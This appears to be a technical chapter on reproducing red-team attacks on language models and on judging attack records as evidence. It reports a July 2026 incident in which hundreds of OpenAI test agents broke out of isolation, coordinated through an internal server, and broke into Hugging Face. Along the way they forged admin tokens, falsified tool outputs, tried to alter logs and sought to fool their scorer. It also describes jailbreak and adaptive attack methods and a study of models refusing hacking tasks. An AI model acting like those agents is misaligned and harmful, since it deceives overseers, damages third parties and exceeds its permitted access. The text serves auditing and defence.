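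In the company's experiment, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the routines that do the model's arithmetic with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

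With these counts, two replies picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, since no single reply made up more than 7.8% of the total. A tester who expected an identical transcript would almost always conclude that the replay had failed, even though both versions of the sentence put Feynman's birth in the same city. For most attacks, it makes more sense to compare the judge's verdicts. For example, two poems with quite different words can both have lines that begin with H, E, R, O and N.

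People who run a model on their own machines can reproduce its replies exactly, but the model runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic set-ups, about 62% longer. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. SGLang also lets the user fix the random draw for each request, so replies can repeat at temperatures above 0.

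The hardware still has to match the original run's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs, as well as the batch size, can change replies even when the model always takes the most probable token. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought. Attacker models in automated tests often reason at length too, so a rerun can diverge before the attacker sends its first message.

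Rounding matters much less for a success rate over many attempts than for a single transcript. When Chao and colleagues ran the same models on their own machines and on a hosted service, the attack success rates differed by at most 1% to 3%. Changes to the model had a larger effect. After they released their collection of attack prompts, the success rate of one method on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%. They think safety patches were the likely cause. Providers can make such changes without announcing them, and outsiders can rarely confirm them.

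An agent's tools add another source of variation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) read transcripts from Cybench and found that GPT-5 got the answer from a solution on the web in three cases and o3 did in one. If a website removed its solution, the same model with the same settings might fail. A tester could save every page the agent visited and serve the copies during a rerun, much as rr does with files. But the agent may request a page it did not visit the first time, which the tester would not have saved.

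### How many replays are enough

Since replies vary, an engineer has to decide how many failed replays should count as evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share p of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, five replays will all fail with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. About one in three engineers who replay it five times will therefore see no success, even though the attack still works.

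To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the engineer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.2 this gives 13.4, so she needs 14 attempts. Thirteen would give her a 94.5% chance. Rarer successes need many more.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that five replays all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
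| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five failures rule out little. By the same formula, an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one case out of twenty.

These figures depend on the attempts being independent, and a tester can lose that independence in several ways without noticing. If the harness answers repeated requests from a cache, 14 replays return the same reply 14 times. A fully deterministic set-up at temperature 0 has the same effect. It is ideal for studying one reply in detail, but to estimate how often the attack works, the tester has to let the random draw vary between attempts.

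Attempts on different goals may not share a success rate. Kim and Lee ran each of their tasks three times. On their second task set, which had 41 tasks about district heating, a GPT model passed 81 of 123 trials (66%). It passed all three trials on 27 tasks and failed all three on the other 14. If every trial had had an independent 66% chance of passing, it would have passed all three on about 12 tasks. The Gemini and Opus models had more mixed results, and 19 and 16 of their passes, respectively, came from tasks they did not pass every time.

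A red-team report that gives only an overall success rate of 20% across many goals doesn't show how many replays an engineer needs to reproduce a success. Each goal might succeed one time in five, in which case she needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or one goal in five might succeed every time, in which case a single replay of that goal is enough. She can tell which only if the record gives the number of attempts and successes for each goal.

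### "It did not replay, so the finding was false"

Suppose the engineer resends the attacker's messages five times, the chatbot never reveals the word, and she closes the report as a false alarm. Her conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

The conditions of her replay may differ from those of the original run, though she assumes they match. If she sent only the request for a poem, the chatbot's context lacked the two refusals from the original run. The provider may also have updated the model, or a colleague may have edited the system prompt. She can check most of this against the attack record, but a provider can make a change without updating the version it reports.

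She also assumes that a real weakness would have appeared within five attempts. That is reasonable if the report claimed that the attack nearly always works. Five failures in a row would happen once in 100,000 times at a 90% success rate, but about a third of the time at 20%. Suppose that before the replays she saw an even chance that the original verdict was a mistake and the attack never works, and that otherwise it works 20% of the time. After five failures, there would still be about a one in four chance that the finding was right. After fourteen, the chance would be about one in 24.

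Her argument also requires a judge that recognises success. Llama Guard, one of the judges that Chao and colleagues tested, missed 60.9% of the responses that the experts had counted as harmful. With such a judge, an attack that worked 20% of the time would appear to work about 8% of the time, and five replays would show no success about two-thirds of the time.

Even if all of this holds, whether the finding was false depends on what the report claimed. If it claimed that the chatbot revealed the word on a particular day, a failed replay weeks later can't refute it. She would need to show that the judge misread the poem or that the record was inaccurate. If it claimed that the chatbot reveals the word whenever anyone requests such a poem, one failure under the same conditions refutes it. Many reports don't specify which claim they are making, so people argue about whether the finding is real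 when they actually disagree about how often the attack works.

The engineer would do better to rescore the original reply first, since this takes almost no effort and directly tests whether the judge was wrong. If the reply still scores as a success, she can replay the attack under the original conditions, choosing the number of replays based on the success rate she wants to detect.

### Treating one success as a stable property

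The opposite mistake is to conclude from one logged success that the chatbot is generally open to that attack. Jarmak warns that the record of a successful run may not show whether another run would end the same way. The risk is greater with automated attackers because they make so many attempts. If an attacker sends 200 messages, each with a 1% chance of success, it has about an 87% chance of at least one success. The message that succeeded will usually fail when resent, and it may be no better than the others.

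A success may also be specific to one target. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models with the same judge. One attack succeeded on every goal against Qwen3-14B and on none against GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Conclusions drawn from a single attack on a single model would therefore have depended heavily on which attack and model were chosen.

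An attack that rarely works can still matter, because real attackers can try again, often at little cost. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If an attack works 1% of the time, 299 attempts make a success likely, and they would take about 80 minutes at the pace of the Llama Scout test. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attack exposes and whether the operator limits attempts.

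A more careful report gives the conditions and the number of successes and attempts. For example, a tester might write that on a given date, a particular version of the chatbot with a particular system prompt revealed the word in 3 of 15 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 4% to 48%. That is still very wide, but readers can see how uncertain the rate is and can add their own attempts to the count.

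### Why old prompts understate an adaptive attacker

Suppose the developer repairs the chatbot by blocking any reply in which the first letters of the lines spell the secret. The engineer resends the recorded messages 14 times, and the chatbot never reveals HERON. She has good evidence that the repair works against those messages. But the attacker in the original run changed its approach after each refusal. If the repaired chatbot had refused it, the attacker might have tried a different kind of word puzzle, and resending the recorded messages doesn't test that.

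In 2024, the more pressing problem was that many studies withheld their prompts, so other researchers could not resend them to check the results. JailbreakBench addressed this with a public store of attacks. Each entry contained the goal, the prompt, the target's response, the verdict and details such as the number of queries the attack had needed. Chao and colleagues fixed the system prompts, set the temperature to 0 and limited replies to 150 tokens by default. They also recorded the evaluation date of each leaderboard submission. The original targets, Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, have long been superseded, so the store is now mainly useful as a historical record and as an example of what to publish.

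Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on unprotected models and resent them to the same models with defences added. One attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 93% to 4% under SmoothLLM, a defence that tests several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The researchers described such results as only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The attacker had chosen the prompts for a model without the defence, so a low success rate could mean that the defence was strong or just that the prompts weren't adapted to it.

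Later work suggests that adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers chose and tuned an attack method for each defence, and each method used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of them, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

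Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring. However, they gave their attackers a lot of computing power and chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence. Their figures therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, and an ordinary one may succeed much less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller but still substantial gap. Defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50.0% of the time when the attacker could adapt.

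The same thing happens when a developer releases a new model. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the earlier version. CAISI then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the measured success rate rose sharply. A developer who had only rerun the old attacks would have overestimated the improvement.

Researchers have therefore begun to preserve attacks as programs that others can run against a new target. Jailbreak Foundry, by Fang and colleagues, uses one language model to plan how to implement a published attack, another to write the code, and a third to check it. The system took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

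That average combines differences ranging from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The typical gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The system made an extra attempt at an attack when its result fell more than ten points short, but not when it came out too high, which pushes the average up. The largest excess came partly from better retries, which made the new program more effective than the original but not a faithful copy of it.

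Fang and colleagues also tested how much the original code helped. For five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when their system could read the code and 66.5% when it had only the paper. The papers reported an average of 77.0%. The code mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and the exact format of a prompt. A tester who wants others to rerun an attack therefore needs to keep the attack's code as well as its description.

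An attack can be runnable without being adaptive. Only six of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry use the target's replies to revise their prompts, and Fang and colleagues ran each with its default settings. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation too, because a general-purpose attack that nobody has adjusted to a defence may fail because of obstacles a real attacker would soon overcome.

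Resending stored prompts is still the best way to check a particular repair, because the chatbot receives the same messages before and after the change. To claim that the repaired chatbot resists attack, the developer needs to run an attacker that can adapt to the repair, and to report how many attempts it was allowed. If the attacker fails, that shows only that this attacker found nothing within that limit.

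## When an attack record can be trusted as evidence

An engineer can usually replay an attack on a chatbot repeatedly, but an attack on a practice network may be impossible to repeat if the harness has destroyed the environment or the developer has withdrawn the model. Anyone who did not witness the attack must then rely on the record. A successful replay shows that the weakness exists, but the tester's account of the first run could still be false.

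### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and accuracy

A record's value as evidence depends on four properties, and a record can have some without the others. Authenticity means the record comes from its supposed author, whether a person or a program. Integrity means nobody has changed it since it was created. Completeness means nothing within its stated scope is missing. Accuracy means it matches what happened.

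Suppose the tester in the secret-word run sends the engineer a log with her name on it. If a colleague wrote the log, it lacks authenticity. If she wrote it but later changed a verdict from failure to success, it lacks integrity. If she played the game four times and sent only the successful run, the record of her test is incomplete, even though every line is genuine. If the judge misread the poem and the harness recorded the verdict word for word, the verdict is inaccurate, even though nobody altered the log.

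A digital signature can help establish authenticity. The harness uses a private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if someone without the private key alters the record, so a signature also protects integrity. But it proves only that someone with the private key signed the record. A tester who controls the key can change the record and sign it again, and a thief who copies the key can produce valid signatures.

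### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log lets readers detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. Such logs rely on hashes, the short strings that PyRIT also uses to check whether two runs had the same set-up. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A hash chain ties each log entry to all the entries before it.

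If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the hash of the entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means that the logger joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the logger uses a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the secret-word run, with invented hashes of four characters each.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
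| 1 | Harness sends the request for a poem | 0000 | 9f3a |
| 2 | The request times out | 9f3a | 41c7 |
| 3 | Harness sends the request again | 41c7 | b20e |

If the tester deletes entry 2, entry 3 still lists 41c7 as the previous entry's hash, but the entry now above it has the hash 9f3a, so a reader can see that something is missing. If she edits entry 2 instead, a reader who recomputes its hash will no longer get 41c7.

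A tester who controls the log file can delete an entry and repair the hash chain. After deleting the second of three entries, she computes a new hash for the last entry from its text and the first entry's hash, 9f3a, and gets, say, 6d05. The shorter chain passes every internal check. An outsider can catch her only if he already has the original final hash, b20e. He doesn't need a copy of the log, because b20e depends on all three entries and no altered version will produce it.

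Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a way to protect the log on a computer that an intruder might later take over. A trusted machine gives the computer a secret key at the start. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

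An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds key 500 but can't compute key 499 from it. She can forge entries from then on, but if she alters an earlier one, the trusted machine will detect the change because it can recompute every key from the first. This method suits tests in which an agent might gain control of a machine partway through a run, provided that the machine starts the log before the agent gets in.

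### Merkle trees and a million entries

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow because an auditor with only the final hash has to follow every link from that entry to the end. In a log of a million entries, a typical check would need about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes, even if each link used a 32-byte hash of the entry in place of its text.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach shortened the check in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They built on the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s. The logger hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains. This last hash is the root. With three entries, the steps are:

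a₁ = H(e₁), a₂ = H(e₂), a₃ = H(e₃)

b = H(a₁ ‖ a₂)

root = H(b ‖ a₃)

Suppose an auditor has the root and the tester wants to prove that entry 2, the timeout, was in the log. She gives him the entry and a membership proof, which consists of the hashes a₁ and a₃. He hashes the entry to get a₂, hashes a₁ and a₂ together to get b, and hashes b and a₃ together to get a root. If it matches the root he already has, the entry was in the log when the logger computed that root.

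The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is the first power of two above a million. The proof is therefore at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a proof of about 800 megabytes from a hash chain with one of 3 kilobytes from their own system.

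Crosby and Wallach assumed that the logger might be dishonest. In their design, auditors keep earlier roots and can demand a short proof that the current log extends an earlier version without changing it. If the logger has rewritten an old entry, it can't produce that proof.

A membership proof also lets a tester show one entry while keeping the others private, which helps when some of them contain secrets that an attack extracted. A hash alone doesn't hide a short or predictable entry, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. The logger can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

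### What timestamps and witnesses add

An intact hash chain shows that its entries have not changed since an outside party received the final hash. It doesn't show that the record is complete. If the tester makes a separate chain for each of her four games and discards three, the remaining chain will still be intact. A chain also can't reveal a retry that the harness never logged.

The hash chain also doesn't ensure accuracy, because a false statement can be hashed as easily as a true one. If a tool reports that a running server is down, the harness will record the report, hash it and link it to the next entry. The log will then contain a false record that is protected against undetected changes.

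An external timestamp limits when someone could have altered a record. The tester sends the final hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the current time. This proves that the record existed by that time, and the service never sees its contents. A timestamp from an hour after the run rules out changes made the following week, but not changes made within the hour.

A timestamp doesn't show that a run was recent, because the tester might have recorded it a month earlier against an older version of the chatbot. To rule this out, an outsider can send the tester a random number just before the run, and the harness can include it in the first log entry. Nobody could have written that entry before receiving the number. If the tester must also register each run with the outsider before it starts, the outsider can ask about any runs that were registered but never filed.

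An independent witness can keep the final hashes or roots, so that the tester can't show one version of the log to the developer and another to an auditor. A witness who observed the events can also help check whether the log is complete and accurate. For example, the company that hosts the chatbot's model may have its own log of requests. If the tester's record contains four requests and the company's contains sixteen, she has left some out. Agreement between the two logs would support both completeness and accuracy, unless one was copied from the other.

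### Evidence from channels the agent cannot write to

An agent's closing statement is weak evidence of what it did. HarnessAudit, a framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), audits agents on tasks such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance request. It takes its evidence from channels that the agents should not be able to manipulate or anticipate.

Before each run, the software derives a set of rules from the task description, such as which agent may open which customer's file, and hides them from the agents. During the run, it records every tool call, resource access and message between agents. It also takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. Scoring starts only after the run has ended. A fixed program compares the trace with the hidden rules, so anyone with the trace can rescore the run.

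In most of the tasks, the agents' tools act on a small database that starts every run with the same contents. The checker can look in the database to find out whether an agent issued a refund.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks. They scored three kinds of boundary separately: which tools an agent used, which resources it opened and what information it passed on. Each score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for a minor violation and 0.30 for a serious one, so four serious violations reduce it to zero.

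Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had the highest task completion score, 0.82, but its average boundary score was only 0.43 and its score for access to resources was 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the OpenClaw harness, had a completion score of 0.56 and a boundary score of 0.77. Someone who judged the agents only by task completion would have preferred Opus and not known that it opened files it should not have.

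Agents scored worse in teams than alone. The score for tool use was 0.91 with a single agent and 0.64 with several, and the score for access to resources was 0.85 and 0.63. In every harness, more than half of the agents on an average task committed some violation. That figure sounds worse than it is, because Liu and colleagues also count tool calls that were merely unnecessary.

HarnessAudit's evidence doesn't depend on what the agents claim, but they may still be able to alter it. For Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, HarnessAudit builds its trace from session files that those programs write as they run. An agent that could write to these files could in principle change the evidence. HarnessAudit only adds lines to the finished trace, but another program with permission to edit the file could still change existing lines. An auditor would want to check the permissions and have the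 harness send regular hashes to another machine.

The agents also did not know the rules, so the tasks gave them no obvious reason to falsify anything. But in a scored hacking test, an agent may believe that its result depends on what the transcript shows.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

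Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of the agents had used Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

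Many of the agents had tasks that appear to have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag captured the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

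The scorer made no such check, but their belief that it did gave them a reason to want transcripts that misrepresented what they had done. This makes the incident an unusually hard test of the records.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Because the two companies had investigated separately, their matching findings are much stronger evidence than a longer log from either one would have been.

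Establishing which agent did what was harder. Agents on the message board used names they had made up. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one Artifactory credential, so a log that identified users by credential did not distinguish between them. Later, agents obtained the key used to sign Artifactory's administrator tokens and made tokens that the server accepted, so a valid signature did not show that an administrator had issued the token.

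### Falsified tool calls

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full recorded reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They could not replay any part of the attack with the model that had done most of it, because OpenAI had withdrawn that model from research use.

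At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained a falsified tool call. In one, a command that should have printed the word REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. The transcript recorded the false output like any other, so the record was inaccurate but its integrity was intact. If OpenAI had kept its transcripts in a hash chain, the chain would have passed every check.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because a different mechanism recorded them. Keeping the transcripts elsewhere protected the stored text, but not the information on its way into them. To get an accurate record, a tester has to keep the agent away from every step between the action and the log entry.

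Wijk and colleagues stress that every falsification they found was a small, obvious test. They looked for transcripts in which an agent had falsified many tool calls to achieve a further goal and found none. They also found no agent that had managed by July 13 to rewrite earlier entries, though many had wanted to.

They can't rule out having missed a subtler falsification, because a good enough one might leave no sign in the transcript. They think this unlikely, since they would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate quality between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes they would have noticed the intermediate attempts. Their first search for deception missed the falsified calls entirely. The later search found the 96 but missed one by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum.

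### How much of the activity the transcripts captured

An attack record can be judged complete only against a stated scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they read came from July 7 or later. Further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, up to July 19, were outside the investigation's scope.

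Within that scope, the investigators needed to know whether they had the transcripts of all the agents that mattered. They couldn't tell this from the transcripts alone, because a missing transcript leaves no gap. But they also had a copy of the message board, which came from a different system. If they had the transcript of an agent that had posted a message, that transcript should include the action that posted it.

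The investigators first used this method on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 random messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writer's transcript for only three of them. OpenAI later found six. In a larger check, OpenAI could trace 25% of around 300 messages about the attack, so the investigators had been working with a minority of the relevant activity.

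OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. This time it had searched for any agent that had used the message board, whether or not it had done anything suspicious. The investigators drew another 100 random messages from July 7 to July 13, excluding file transfers, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

The AI agent found the exact action for 93 of the messages. The investigators believe another six came from agents in the set, although the action was missing, and they could not trace the last one. The rows of their published table add up to 101, so one of these counts may be off by one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

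The two figures differ because most of the transcripts had small gaps. Three of the sampled messages were sent between half an hour and about three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended. Two more, both written by one agent, came from periods lost when the system reset that agent's container, which erased recent activity from both its transcript and its memory. The agent later found messages of its own on the board and noted that it did not remember sending them.

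Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. A second method gave some support to the estimate. The investigators worked out how long the container resets had lasted and calculated that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

Tracing messages this way can't detect activity that left no message on the board. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, and the investigators' searches suggested that the other channels carried much less.

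The sample would also miss any message that an agent had deleted from the board. By July 19, agents had gained enough control of the server to make deletion feasible, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they consider it unlikely that deletions affected the copy much. A running hash of the board, stored on a machine that the agents could not reach, would have let the investigators check for deletions.

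### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which of two agents had acted first, and so which might have learned from the other.

The investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example because a command had printed the date. They assumed the entries between two such points were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:10 with nine entries in between, they dated those entries one minute apart.

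To test this, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where the method works best. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most.

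The known times came from the transcript's tool outputs, which some agents had learned to falsify. The investigators discarded times that conflicted with the transcript's order or fell outside its start and end. This would catch crude forgeries but miss any false time that was plausible.

Even rare errors in a record can affect the conclusions drawn from it. One apparently falsified tool call seemed to predate the message board, which would mean that an agent had developed the technique alone. The investigators think it more likely that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the call was not falsified. A timestamp for each action would probably have settled the matter.

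The investigators' timeline agrees with OpenAI's on the main events. OpenAI puts the first command the agents ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and Wijk and colleagues put it that afternoon. But both timelines rely largely on OpenAI's data, so they don't corroborate each other the way Hugging Face's separate records corroborate OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's account of its logs

The two reports appear to conflict on whether tampering by models affected the records. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they do not comment on the difference.

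Both statements could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log from the transcripts the investigators received. Or OpenAI may have meant attempts to change existing entries, which the investigators also believe had failed by July 13. In ExploitGym, the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a false tool output about how it did so could not have affected the score.

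It matters which explanation is right. Wijk and colleagues think that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents got their flags, that model would have read transcripts like theirs, and so it would have read the falsified outputs too. OpenAI now plans to extend its automated monitoring, which examines tool actions as well as reasoning, to all work in which a model has tools. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by comparing the 96 transcripts with falsified calls to what its graders and monitors received for the same runs.

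## Finding what matters in millions of transcripts

When Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, they already knew that an attack had taken place and roughly which agents had carried it out. A developer checking its own tests for anything similar may have hundreds of millions of transcripts, too many to read, and not know which ones to open. It has to decide how to search them and how much to conclude if the search finds nothing.

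### Five ways to search, from cheapest to most expensive

Suppose a tester has run the secret-word test a million times. She doesn't trust the judge, so she wants to search the transcripts herself for every run where the chatbot revealed HERON.

A reviewer can start with metadata that software can count without interpreting any text, such as the number of messages, the tokens used and the tools called. A run with no replies probably crashed, and an unusually long reply may be something other than a refusal. These checks take very little computation, but they are only a rough guide, since a long reply may still be a refusal.

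A keyword search looks for particular words or patterns. If she searches whole transcripts for HERON, all million will match, because the word is in the system prompt. If she searches only the chatbot's replies, she will find the ones that state it outright but miss the poem.

In a language-model scan, a model answers the same question about every text, such as whether a reply reveals or hints at the secret word. A good model would recognise the poem. But the tester pays for every text the model reads, and the model's mistakes are harder to predict than a keyword search's.

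She could instead give an AI agent a goal and let it decide how to search. The agent can write its own keyword searches, follow a clue from one log to another and look for kinds of leak she hadn't thought of. But it can skip a whole folder of transcripts without her noticing, whereas a scan covers every text she gives it.

Human reading is usually the slowest and most expensive method. At two minutes per run, one person working full-time would need about 17 years to read a million runs. Testers therefore tend to use cheap methods on every transcript and expensive ones only on the transcripts that remain.

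### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant transcripts that the search flags.

precision = relevant transcripts flagged / all transcripts flagged

recall = relevant transcripts flagged / all relevant transcripts

Suppose the chatbot leaked the word in 1,000 of the million runs. A scan flags 1,500 runs, and 900 of them are real leaks. The scan's precision is 900/1,500 = 60%, and its recall is 900/1,000 = 90%.

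The tester can estimate precision by reading some of the flagged runs. Recall is much harder to estimate because the 100 leaks the scan missed are among 998,500 unflagged runs. An unflagged run picked at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a leak.

When a search has several stages, recall matters most at the start, since later stages can't recover what an earlier one discarded. If a keyword search catches 90% of the leaks and a scan of its results catches 80% of those, the combined recall is only 72%. Low precision at the start is less serious, though it leaves more transcripts for the later stages to process.

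### UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute applied all of these methods except searching agents to transcripts from its hacking tests. Nine models from two developers had attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest models from each developer had solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The institute wanted to know whether such pass rates reflected what the models could do.

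The researchers first read a small number of failed attempts themselves. This was the most labor-intensive method, but they didn't yet know what to search for. Some models refused the task outright, while others worked for a while, then declared it impossible or asked the user for help. The researchers then used less labor-intensive methods to find out how common these problems were.

The length of the transcripts revealed the most serious problem. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of those from one model, which the institute calls B4, had around 800. In these long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The harness marked the flag as wrong, and B4 refused again. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

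The scoring counted all these attempts as failures, so B4's pass rate didn't measure its ability. A model that solves 28% of its attempts and refuses 30% has solved 40% of those it didn't refuse. Neither figure measures its ability, because the tasks it refused may have been easier or harder than the others. The institute could not tell how many of the refused tasks B4 could have solved, but thought its pass rate might have been much higher without the refusals.

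In another metadata check, token counts showed that two models from the same developer had hardly reasoned at all, although the researchers had set reasoning to "high" for every model that supported it. A tester who relied on the configuration file would have missed this.

A keyword search for one common refusal sentence found it in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from B5, a newer model. Another 31% of B5's transcripts contained a usage policy warning. But a language model scan of a smaller set of transcripts found hardly any refusals from B5. These results may not conflict, because the keyword search counted any transcript containing the sentence, while the scan measured the share of messages in a transcript that contained a refusal. A transcript with one refusal in 800 messages would count as a match in the keyword search but score only about 0.1% in the scan.

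The scan used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each message for a given statement or something equivalent. The researchers first tried giving it whole transcripts, but single messages gave more reliable results. In three models, between 20% and 60% of the messages claimed that the task was unsolvable, requested more information or told the user what to do, and no single keyword would have found all of these.

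The researchers spot-checked the scan's positive and negative results but did not measure its precision or recall. They also left the models' reasoning out of the scan. The scan is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

Scanning 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30, or 33p each. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement, and scanning 481 million would cost about £160 million. These figures are rough, because the 90 transcripts were unusually long and model prices vary. Even so, a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts needs a cheaper first stage.

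### Anthropic's search of its own tests

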